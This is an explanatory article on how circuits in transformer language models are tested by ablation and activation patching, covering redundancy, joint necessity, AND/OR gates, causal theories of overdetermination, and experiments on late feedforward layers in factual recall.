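# Redundancy and Collective Necessity of Circuits in Transformer Language Models

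## What are circuits, and how are they tested by removing parts of a model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of such a network produce a given behaviour, and how. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit. To test a proposed circuit, they usually disable parts of the model during a run, which they call ablation, and compare the answer with the intact model's.

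Removing one part of a model often changes its answer little, but removing several such parts together can stop the model from producing that answer. An experimenter who removes only one part at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that none of the parts matters. Interpreting these experiments correctly requires some knowledge of how a transformer works and what "removing" a part means in practice.

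### One prompt through a transformer

A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here each of the five words can count as one token. A lookup table called the embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. The length is 1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of the early research used. The model then has one running vector at each of the five positions, and each layer adds to all of them.

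Attention heads move information between positions. At "is", a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the running vector at "is". A head with a large weight on "Poland" can therefore bring information about Poland to the position where the model makes its prediction. Information flows only forwards, so the vector at "Poland" receives nothing from "is".

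Each layer also has a feedforward layer (papers call it the MLP or FFN as well), which processes every position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. This output, too, goes into the running vector by addition:

x after the layer = x before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the feedforward layer

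*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view, common in later work on circuits, that the running vector is a shared channel called the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a head in layer 3 can influence a feedforward layer in layer 20 directly, without going through the layers between them.

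After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Many experiments track the logit margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specified wrong one, for instance "Warsaw" minus "Kraków".

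The final vector is a sum, and multiplying it by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. The logit of "Warsaw" therefore splits into one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head and one for each feedforward layer. This split is exact only if we hold the final rescaling factor fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full formula. Removing a component deletes its term and can also change the terms of later components, because each of them takes the running sum as its input.

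### Circuits, sufficiency and necessity

A component is any part of a model that an experimenter can remove, such as an attention head, a feedforward layer or a whole layer. If the components are the nodes of a graph and the flow of information between them forms its edges, a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use this definition in *Interpretability in the Wild*, whose example became the standard one. They gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, unfinished sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task.

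In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit more cautiously, as a small subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures recovery.

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers keep it and ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads in their circuit but also left all the feedforward layers in place, so their test showed only that the heads suffice with those layers' help. The intact GPT-2 small favoured "Mary" over "John" by an average margin of 3.56, and the ablated model came within 0.46 of that, which is 87% of the full performance.

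Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary by removing it and keeping the rest of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on subject-verb agreement in five Pythia models, a family of small research models. Their circuits were selected connections between model components. On their own, these circuits kept an average of 89.5–93.8% of the intact models' accuracy. When only those connections were removed, accuracy fell to 0.89% or less.

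Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Disabling the head breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. Restoring only the head's original output in a run on two random words does not bring back "Prize", because the neuron also depends on "Peace", so the head is not sufficient. Restoring the neuron's output does bring it back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a single transformer block, proves more generally that the repair from restoring a component and the harm from removing it are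 different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions.

Even a sufficient circuit may omit parts that the model uses, so Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness. If a circuit is complete, it and the whole model should still perform alike after any set of the circuit's components is removed from both. Their own circuit failed this test. A step-by-step search found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, most of the original margin of 3.56. They also tested for minimality, which requires that each component in the circuit make a difference once some other set is removed. All their heads passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original margin.

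Necessity has a complication of its own, since removing any large set of components does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define it against a control:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of the same size and kind − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

In five models of roughly two to four billion parameters, removing a task's circuit of heads and feedforward layers clearly hurt performance on five of six tasks. But removing a different task's circuit hurt almost as much. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A circuit can therefore be necessary for a task without being very specific to it.

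### What goes in the place of a removed component

A component's output is one vector in a sum, so an experimenter who removes it has to choose what to replace it with, and each replacement tests something different about the model.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Question for "The capital of Poland is" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Replaces the output with zeros | Does "Warsaw" survive if this component adds nothing? |
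| Mean ablation | Replaces the output with its average over many prompts | Does "Warsaw" survive if this component supplies only what those prompts have in common? |
| Resample ablation | Replaces the output with the one from another prompt, such as "The capital of China is" | Does "Warsaw" survive without this component's information about which country it is? |
| Restoring patch | Runs the China prompt and inserts the component's output from the Poland prompt | Is this one output enough to bring back "Warsaw"? |
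| Attention knockout | Sets chosen attention weights to zero in chosen layers | Does "is" need to receive information directly from "Poland" in these layers? |

Zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, and zero ablation removes that constant along with the information being studied. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced outputs with averages instead. They took these averages over sentences with the same grammar as their original ones but with three unrelated names. The original sentences all repeat one name, and averaging over them would have preserved that clue.

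Resample ablation changes only what differs between two prompts, and it tends to keep the model closer to states that occur in ordinary use. But a single replacement prompt may be unrepresentative, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 prompts in *The Hydra Effect*. The choice among zero, mean and resample ablation can change which circuit an experimenter finds.

Activation patching means copying a component's output from one run into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter first records every component's output in two runs, one on "The Colosseum is in" and one on "The Louvre is in". In a third run, the experimenter repeats one of the prompts, replaces a chosen component's output with the one recorded on the other prompt, and measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Putting Louvre outputs into the Colosseum run tests which components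 are necessary for the answer "Rome". This is resample ablation, which some papers call noising. The reverse, denoising, puts Colosseum outputs into the Louvre run to test which components are sufficient to restore "Rome".

The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can detect. Comparing the Colosseum with the Louvre identifies components that handle the landmark, and comparing the English prompt with an Italian translation identifies those that handle the language. Ending one prompt with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of" identifies components that select which fact to recall. A component that produces the same output for both prompts will look irrelevant, even if the model depends on it.

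Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another while leaving the component's other work intact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weights became exactly zero. They applied this to a sliding window of 9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 layers in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 factual prompts that it had completed correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the remaining tokens cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. However, the knockout blocks only the direct route. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about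 the company may already have reached the position of "owned", and can still reach the last position from there.

### Decoding the residual stream early

Unlike ablation, the logit lens, a technique from 2020, lets an experimenter watch an answer form without interfering with the run. The experimenter takes the residual stream after a middle layer, applies the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix as though no layers remained, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

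Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied it to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Their prompt gave the capital of Somalia as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. Layers 0 to 11 decoded as nonsense. The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They traced the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" to the output of the feedforward layer in layer 19. When they added the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" to the prompt, "Warsaw" was the top token from layer 16 on, and "Poland" was not the top token at any earlier layer.

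*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that information may take a different form in middle layers than in the last one. A failure to decode "Warsaw" at layer 12 is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing there. Even when decoding succeeds, showing that later layers use the information requires an intervention, such as activation patching. Researchers still use both kinds of tool. For example, the AI agent that carries out interpretability experiments in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) can use both the logit lens and activation patching.

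### Direct and total effects

Multiplying a single component's output by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect, which is how much that component itself adds to the logit of "Warsaw". Ablating the component and running the rest of the model gives its total effect, which also includes the effect of any resulting changes in later components.

McGrath and colleagues define a component's total effect and direct effect in terms of causal inference. Let Y be the score of interest, and let do(Z = z′) mean that the experimenter forces component Z to output z′. The total effect is Y under do(Z = z′), with all later components recomputed, minus Y in the intact run. The direct effect is the same difference with every other component frozen at its output from the intact run.

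Suppose the margin of "Warsaw" over "Kraków" is 6. Head A contributes 3, a later feedforward layer B contributes 1, and everything else contributes 2. The experimenter replaces A's output with zeros.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact | A removed, B frozen | A removed, B depended on A | A removed, B compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedforward layer B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
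| Everything else | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Margin** | **6** | **3** | **2** | **4.5** |

Removing A while B is frozen lowers the margin by 3, which is A's direct effect. In a real ablation, B's output can also change. If B depends on A's output, B contributes less and the total drop is 4. If B contributes more when A is missing, which researchers call self-repair, the total drop is only 1.5, so the ablation understates A's direct effect by half.

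A component's direct and total effects can also differ because of the position it writes to. Only components that write to the last position have a direct effect on the answer. A feedforward layer that adds facts about Poland at the position of "Poland" has a direct effect of zero, but its total effect may be large if a later head carries those facts to "is".

### Recall and analogy

Much of the research on removing late layers uses two kinds of task. In factual recall, the prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model has to supply an attribute that the prompt does not contain. For example, it should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Merullo and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, and contrast them with extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt and the model can copy it. Whether one letter is capitalised can determine which kind a task is. If a prompt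 mentions a "brown" sheet of paper and its worked example has a capitalised answer, the model has to produce "Brown", which is not in the prompt, whereas with a lowercase example it can copy "brown".

An analogy test gives one complete pair and half of another, as in "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to what?" It was used on older systems that assigned each word a single fixed vector before it was used on language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) solved such analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gave a result near the vector for Rome. Merullo and colleagues found something similar inside GPT-2 medium. They took the feedforward output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and substituted it for several late feedforward outputs in a run on a meaningless repeating pattern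 that led the model to predict "China". The substitution promoted "Beijing". Across all the countries they tested, the correct capital became the top token 21.3% of the time.

A one-shot prompt, meaning a prompt with one worked example, can belong to both families. The prompt "France: Paris, Poland:" doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to recall it. The prompt is also an analogy, because only the pair of France and Paris indicates that the relation is "capital of" and not, say, "largest river". If the model fails after an ablation, the ablation may have damaged its recall of the capital or its ability to work out the relation from the example. Merullo and colleagues' prompts asked explicitly for "the capital of Poland", which makes the example less important and the task closer to plain recall. They also ran a version that contained the answer. If an ablation makes the model fail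 without the answer but not with it, the model can still process the question and produce a city name, so the ablation more likely damaged recall.

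## How can a group of components be necessary when no member is?

Suppose two attention heads each carry information about Poland to the end of the prompt "The capital of Poland is", and either head is enough for the model to answer "Warsaw". Removing either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes the model fail. A group can also be necessary without such duplication. If several different contributions add up to put the score for "Warsaw" well above the scores for other answers, the model may still answer correctly after losing any one of them, but not after losing two.

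A component is individually necessary for a behaviour if removing it alone makes the behaviour fail. A group is jointly necessary if removing all its members together makes the behaviour fail, whether or not any single removal does. Experimenters must decide what counts as failure, for example a wrong top token. Joint necessity alone means little, because the set of all the model's components is jointly necessary for everything the model does. The informative groups are minimal, meaning that removing only some members leaves the behaviour intact. The two heads above form a minimal group. Adding an unrelated third head would keep the group jointly necessary, but it would no longer be minimal.

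### Two routes to one answer

Let effect(A) be the drop in the logit margin when an experimenter removes component A. The interaction between A and B compares their joint removal with the two single removals:

I(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

The difference effect(A and B) − effect(A) is the damage from removing B in a model that already lacks A. The interaction is therefore also the change in B's effect when A is removed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) interprets it this way. B matters more without A if the interaction is positive, and less if it is negative.

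Ignoring competing answers for now, suppose a model has two routes to the right answer, each of which can raise that answer's logit by 3. How the routes interact depends on how later parts of the model combine them.

| How the routes combine | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two (OR) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 − 0 − 0 = +3 |
| Minimum of the two (AND) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 |
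| Sum of the two | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 |

In the OR case, neither route is individually necessary, but the pair is a minimal jointly necessary group. In the AND case, each route is individually necessary, and removing the second does no further damage because removing the first has already eliminated the behavior. In the additive case, removing a route has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

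GPT-2 small has AND-like pairs of heads in its circuit for completing sentences that end like "John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and later heads use this to steer the answer away from "John". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports negative interactions for all 36 pairs of an early and a late head, from −0.004 to −0.503. The late heads matter less once an early head stops supplying them with information.

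Papers disagree about what to call the two signs, so readers have to check each paper's formula to know what "redundancy" means. It would be the natural name for positive interaction, which marks the OR case, where one route can stand in for the other. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which examines medical language models, instead uses it for negative interaction, on the grounds that the two effects overlap. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, removing attention heads and selected parts of the feedforward layers together did about 24% less damage than the separate removals added up to. That could equally mean that the heads and the feedforward parts are steps in a single route, which is the opposite of one being a backup for the other.

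For three components, the interaction is whatever part of the joint effect the single and pairwise effects do not explain:

I(A, B, C) = effect(A, B and C) − effect(A and B) − effect(A and C) − effect(B and C) + effect(A) + effect(B) + effect(C)

The same pattern of alternating signs, known as inclusion-exclusion, extends to groups of any size. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use it to split the effect of removing a group into one interaction for every subgroup, where the interaction for a single component is just its own effect. They needed this because removing components one at a time can miss backups. In GPT-2 small, removing three heads that write the answer "Mary" together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum from removing each of the eleven separately.

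Testing components in pairs can miss redundancy among three or more. Suppose three routes each supply 3 logits and the model takes the maximum. Removing any one or two of them leaves the output unchanged, so all the pairwise interactions are zero, but removing all three lowers the output by 3 logits. Testing every group is impractical. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the total number of groups of all sizes doubles with each additional head.

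### How the measure can create or hide redundancy

If a rival answer has a logit of 2 in the additive case, the right answer's margin over it is 6 − 2 = 4 in the intact model, 1 after either route is removed, and −2 after both are removed. The model still answers correctly after losing either route but fails after losing both. Scoring answers only as right or wrong therefore gives the same pattern as the OR case, even though the routes don't interact in their effect on the logits.

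| Measure | Intact | Without one route | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer, if only two answers compete | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.36 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

If the competing answer is stronger, worth 4 logits, the margin falls from 2 to −1 when one route is removed and to −4 when both are. Removing either route alone now makes the model fail, so the interaction in accuracy is −1 and the same two additive routes look like an AND. Apparent redundancy therefore depends on the measure and on how close the competing answers are, as well as on how the model combines its components.

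*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found a real case of this in models that answer questions about images. The test examples pitted what an image shows against what the model learned in training, and the experimenters removed the heads that promote the answer from training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 such heads changed the answer in some examples, and in 85.5% of those, no single removal did. Single removals did lower the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads were contributing separately rather than acting only as backups. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

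Accuracy is the right measure of whether the model can still do the task, but the logit margin is better for testing whether one component replaces another. A rival answer shifts the margin by a constant, so it doesn't create an interaction between components. Even the margin is not perfectly additive, because removing any component can change the final rescaling factor.

### Necessary groups and sufficient sets

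Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term monotonicity for the assumption that if a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour, every larger set that contains it is enough too. Under this assumption, a group is necessary exactly when it shares at least one component with every sufficient set.

To see why, suppose that a group shares no component with some sufficient set. Removing the group leaves that set intact, and the other remaining components cannot break the behaviour, so the behaviour survives and the group is not necessary. Conversely, if the behaviour survives the group's removal, the remaining components form a sufficient set that shares nothing with the group. Only the first half of this argument relies on monotonicity.

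In the OR case, routes A and B are each sufficient alone, so a group must include both to overlap with every sufficient set. In the AND case, the only sufficient set is the pair, so either route alone overlaps with it. A model can also have several overlapping necessary groups. Suppose three routes each contribute 3 logits against a rival's 5. The margin is 4 with all three routes, 1 with two and −2 with one, so the sufficient sets are the three pairs and the full trio. No single route belongs to all of these sets, but any two routes include a member of each. Every pair is therefore a minimal jointly necessary group, and there is no basis for singling out one pair as the one the behaviour depends on.

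Hadad and colleagues prove that, under monotonicity, the smallest sufficient circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one component from every necessary group. Experimenters can therefore use even an incomplete list of necessary groups to calculate a lower limit on the size of any sufficient circuit. The researchers searched for necessary groups of up to three components in small image classifiers, and none of the circuits they found was smaller than this limit.

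The assumption that adding components never hurts fails in real models, because some components lower the right answer's margin. Suppose A and B each add 3 logits to the margin and a third component, O, subtracts 4. The intact model has a margin of 2. Without B, the margin is 3 − 4 = −1 and the model fails, so B is individually necessary. Removing both B and O leaves A alone, which is sufficient with a margin of 3. A necessary component can thus belong to a larger group that is not necessary, which would be impossible if adding components never hurt.

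Such components are not rare. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which removing certain heads improved performance. GPT-2 has heads that suppress the correct name in the "Mary and John" task, and other components erase what earlier ones have written. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) may have found a related effect in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Zeroing two heads separately lowered the score by a total of 2.244, so at least one of them must have lowered it by 1.122 or more. Zeroing both together lowered it by only 0.732. Removing the less damaging head must therefore have repaired some of the damage from removing the other. The paper calls this pair redundant, but neither an OR nor an AND produces that pattern.

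Hadad and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with XOR, a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Their toy circuit has one component that supplies the right answer and two more that cancel each other. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing the cancelling pair together does not. A search that removes one component at a time would stop too early and keep all three.

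Their remedy is a stricter standard for sufficiency. A circuit must give nearly the same output as the full model while the excluded components take any combination of values from a specified range. Restoring an excluded component then cannot break the circuit, as long as the range covers that component's normal outputs. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, proving this took about 90 minutes per circuit, while ordinary ablation tests took a fraction of a second. But only 33–63% of the circuits from those ordinary tests met the stricter standard. No one can yet run such proofs on a large language model, so monotonicity remains an assumption there, and experimenters have to check it by removing groups of components.

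### Finding AND, OR and ADDER gates

The direction of a patching experiment determines which kind of group it can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda show this for two components that feed a third, which acts as an AND or an OR of its inputs. Noising starts from the original prompt, with both components working. Disturbing either one then changes the result of an AND but not of an OR, which needs only one working input. Denoising starts with both components disturbed. Restoring either one brings back the result of an OR but not of an AND, which needs both.

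In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues used this asymmetry to classify the connections in a circuit. They ran each circuit search once with noising and once with denoising. They assigned connections found only with noising to AND gates, those found only with denoising to OR gates, and those found with both to ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately.

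A single unit in a feedforward layer can implement any of these gates. In the researchers' toy model, two heads each output 1 when present, and x is the sum of their outputs. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. ReLU(x − 1) is an AND because it gives 1 when both heads are present and 0 otherwise. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR because it gives 1 when either or both heads are present and 0 otherwise. ReLU(x) adds the two outputs.

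Chen and colleagues checked the classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same receiving component and measuring how much of that component's effect on the output remained. They used KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The last column shows the interaction formula applied to their averages.

| Gate | Effect with both connections | Effect with only one | Effect with neither | Interaction |
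|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |

The signs match the three simple cases. The method partly guarantees this, because the researchers had already sorted the connections by how they respond to single changes. The gates also matched what earlier work had established about the heads' functions. On the "Mary and John" task, AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, such as one that detects a repeated name and one that tracks which token came before, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

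The usual searches rely on noising and so tend to miss OR gates. Some of them permanently delete each connection that seems not to matter. Once such a search deletes one input of an OR gate, the other becomes essential, so the search keeps it. Which input survives depends on the order of the search. The resulting circuit works well by itself because one input is enough, but removing that circuit from the model leaves the other input in place. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 5,000 connections on the "Mary and John" task. With one search method, the model had 29% accuracy after they removed the circuit found by noising and 9% after they removed the one found by the combined search. The corresponding accuracies were 26% and 21% with a second method, and 21% and 11% with a third.

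The same gap could matter to anyone who wants to delete a behaviour from a model. In a small trial with a dataset of harmful answers, removing the circuits found by two standard searches left the model with 29% and 31% accuracy at reproducing those answers, compared with 13% for the combined search.

The classification has limits. ADDER connections are misclassified if the noising and denoising searches keep different numbers of connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the two numbers about equal. The proportions of the three gates varied with the search method, so they are a poor guide to how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains. KL divergence is also not a linear function of the logits, so contributions that add up in the logits could still appear as a gate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot identify XOR.

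### The same component on different prompts

Whether a component is necessary also depends on the prompt. A small, informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a 24-layer model from 2024, used prompts that listed four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango) and then repeated three of them. The model had to supply the missing one. One prompt repeated peach, orange and grape, so the answer was "Mango". The other repeated peach, mango and grape, so the answer was "Orange".

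On the first version, the logit of "Mango" exceeded that of "Orange" by 9.35. Zeroing all 16 attention heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of this margin. On the second version, "Orange" led by 10.72 in the intact model, but the same ablation left the two logits within 0.08 of each other. Testing only the first version would have suggested that attention in layer 12 was dispensable.

The order of the fruits may explain the difference. In the first version, the model could either copy by continuing the original list or work out which fruit is missing. The second version changes the order, so the model would have to work out the missing fruit. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a single pair of prompts with zero ablation shows only that such a reversal can happen.

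Patching revealed an AND-like pair of heads inside the layer. Copying head 4's output from the "Mango" run into the "Orange" run moved the margin 17.2% of the way towards "Mango", and copying head 9's output moved it by the same amount. Copying both moved it 74.8% of the way, more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

A claim of necessity therefore needs to specify the prompts as well as the behaviour. Averages can hide this dependence on the prompt, because a component that is essential on one prompt in ten and irrelevant on the rest can have the same average effect on accuracy as one that matters slightly on every prompt.

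### Overdetermination and actual causes

Philosophers of causation have long discussed the OR case, which they call overdetermination. A common test of causation in law and philosophy is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Single ablation applies this test to a component. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the test's weakness with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either is enough to start the fire, the fire is the maximum of two binary variables, one for each event. It would have happened without the lightning and also without the match, so the test implies that neither caused it. If the fire needs both, it is the minimum of the two variables, and the test correctly identifies each as a cause.

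Halpern's definition has three conditions for a set of events to be a cause of an outcome:

1. The events and the outcome really happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the events had been different, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

When either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of a cause. If no other variables are held fixed, such a cause is the same as a minimal jointly necessary group. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause, just as minimality excludes the unrelated third head.

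*What caused what?* (2017) objects that this verdict arguably gets the logic backwards, since it names the pair of sparks as the cause when one spark is enough and the single sparks as causes when both are needed. The paper's own account does the opposite. The disagreement resembles the difference between noising and denoising. When either spark is enough, preventing the fire requires removing both, but starting it requires only one. Both accounts describe the same forest correctly, and which is more useful depends on whether the aim is to break a behaviour or to produce it.

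*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a way to give each contributor a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that contributor alone. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If either of two routes is enough to produce an outcome (an OR), each would have responsibility 1/2. Because votes that add up can also have responsibility below 1, this measure, like accuracy, cannot distinguish a duplicate from one of many separate contributions.

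Backups raise a different problem, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, yet it seems clear that Suzy broke it. Halpern's second condition gives this result by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so that the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. Researchers do much the same when they freeze all other components to measure a direct effect. By this standard, a component that stays idle until another fails is not a cause of the intact model's answer. It may still belong to a minimal jointly necessary group, since the model can lose the main component or the backup but not both.

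*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these distinctions to interpretability research. Backup heads are a case of preemption, and an experimenter can look for them by removing the main component and then testing the rest. Simultaneous overdetermination is harder to detect because removing components one at a time doesn't reveal where to start. Mueller recommends both ablating components where they are active and activating them where they are normally inactive, and counting a component as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. At the time, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and Mueller thought most parallel causes were additive and therefore individually detectable.

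The OR gates in GPT-2 small are later evidence that such redundancy occurs, at least in a small model. Chen and colleagues removed single connections and left the sending heads intact. Cutting one head's connection to a later component cannot change the output of another head that feeds the same component, because the model has already computed that output. The second head therefore did not switch on as a backup in response to the cut. Either the remaining input was already enough for the receiving component, or later components made up for the loss.

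## What happens to recall and simple analogies when late feedforward layers are removed together?

In 2023, Merullo and colleagues removed feedforward layers from language models one after another, starting from the top. The models lost the ability to recall answers from training well before they lost the ability to copy answers from the prompt. Before this, the researchers had used the logit lens to find where an answer appears, and had moved one layer's output into unrelated text to see its effect there.

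### Three stages on the way to "Warsaw"

The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion, released in 2022). The main tasks were naming a capital city, giving an object's colour with its first letter capitalised, and putting a verb into the past tense. Each prompt included one worked example.

In GPT-2 medium, "Poland" appeared first, and feedforward layer 19 then replaced it with "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues call these two steps argument formation and function application. In the notation f(x), "Poland" is the argument x, "capital of" is the function f, and "Warsaw" is the result. In the third stage, saturation, the answer remains the top prediction and the remaining layers change little.

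To see how general this was, they tracked the reciprocal rank of the argument and answer tokens, which is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second and so on. On average, the argument's reciprocal rank rose and then fell as the answer overtook it. Most of the models had this crossing on the three tasks, at similar relative depths even though some had far more layers than others. The plots include only prompts that the model answered correctly.

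Pavlick (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, a talk about this research, contrasts two possibilities. The model may have a separate association for each country, such as Poland with Warsaw, or it may infer a general function from the worked example and apply it to the next country. "Warsaw" would replace "Poland" in either case, so a crossing does not show what layer 19 has learned.

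### Moving the output into unrelated text

Transplanting layer 19's output into a repeating pattern suggests that the output means something like "capital of" rather than only "Warsaw". The pattern, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", doesn't mention capitals, and the model normally continues it with "China". The transplanted output promoted "Beijing", whereas a vector that meant only "Warsaw" should have promoted "Warsaw".

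A fixed vector can do this because the model adds it to what is already in the residual stream. Let x be the rest of the final vector, v the transplanted one, and u the unembedding vector of a given token. With the final rescaling held fixed, and leaving aside any response from later layers,

logit of the token = u · x + u · v

The second term is the same in every text. Suppose x gives "China" a logit of 9, "Beijing" 6 and "Warsaw" 2, and v adds −1, 4 and 5 respectively. "Beijing" then has the highest total at 10, with "China" at 8 and "Warsaw" at 7, even though v adds the most to "Warsaw". The transplanted vector raises the logits of capitals in general, and the information about China already in the stream determines which capital ranks highest.

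The right answer became the top token in 53.5% of cases for capitalising a word, 21.3% for naming a capital city and 7.8% for forming the past tense. The targets also rose in the ranking when they did not reach the top. Capital cities went from roughly 10th place to 3rd, and the past tenses of regular verbs from 7th to 3rd. Irregular verbs rose from 6th to 3rd, so the past-tense vector was not merely adding "-ed". The vector for capital cities also worked on US states, whose capitals rose from about 17th place to 4th.

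These results support a general function, but they do not show that layer 19 can carry it out alone. The researchers replaced the outputs of all the feedforward layers from 18 to 23 with the same vector. Replacing the output of a single layer did not seem to be enough, probably because the vector is then one term in a long sum and the other late layers keep adding outputs suited to the repeating pattern. Replacing all six outputs inserts the vector six times and also removes what those layers would have contributed, and the test cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

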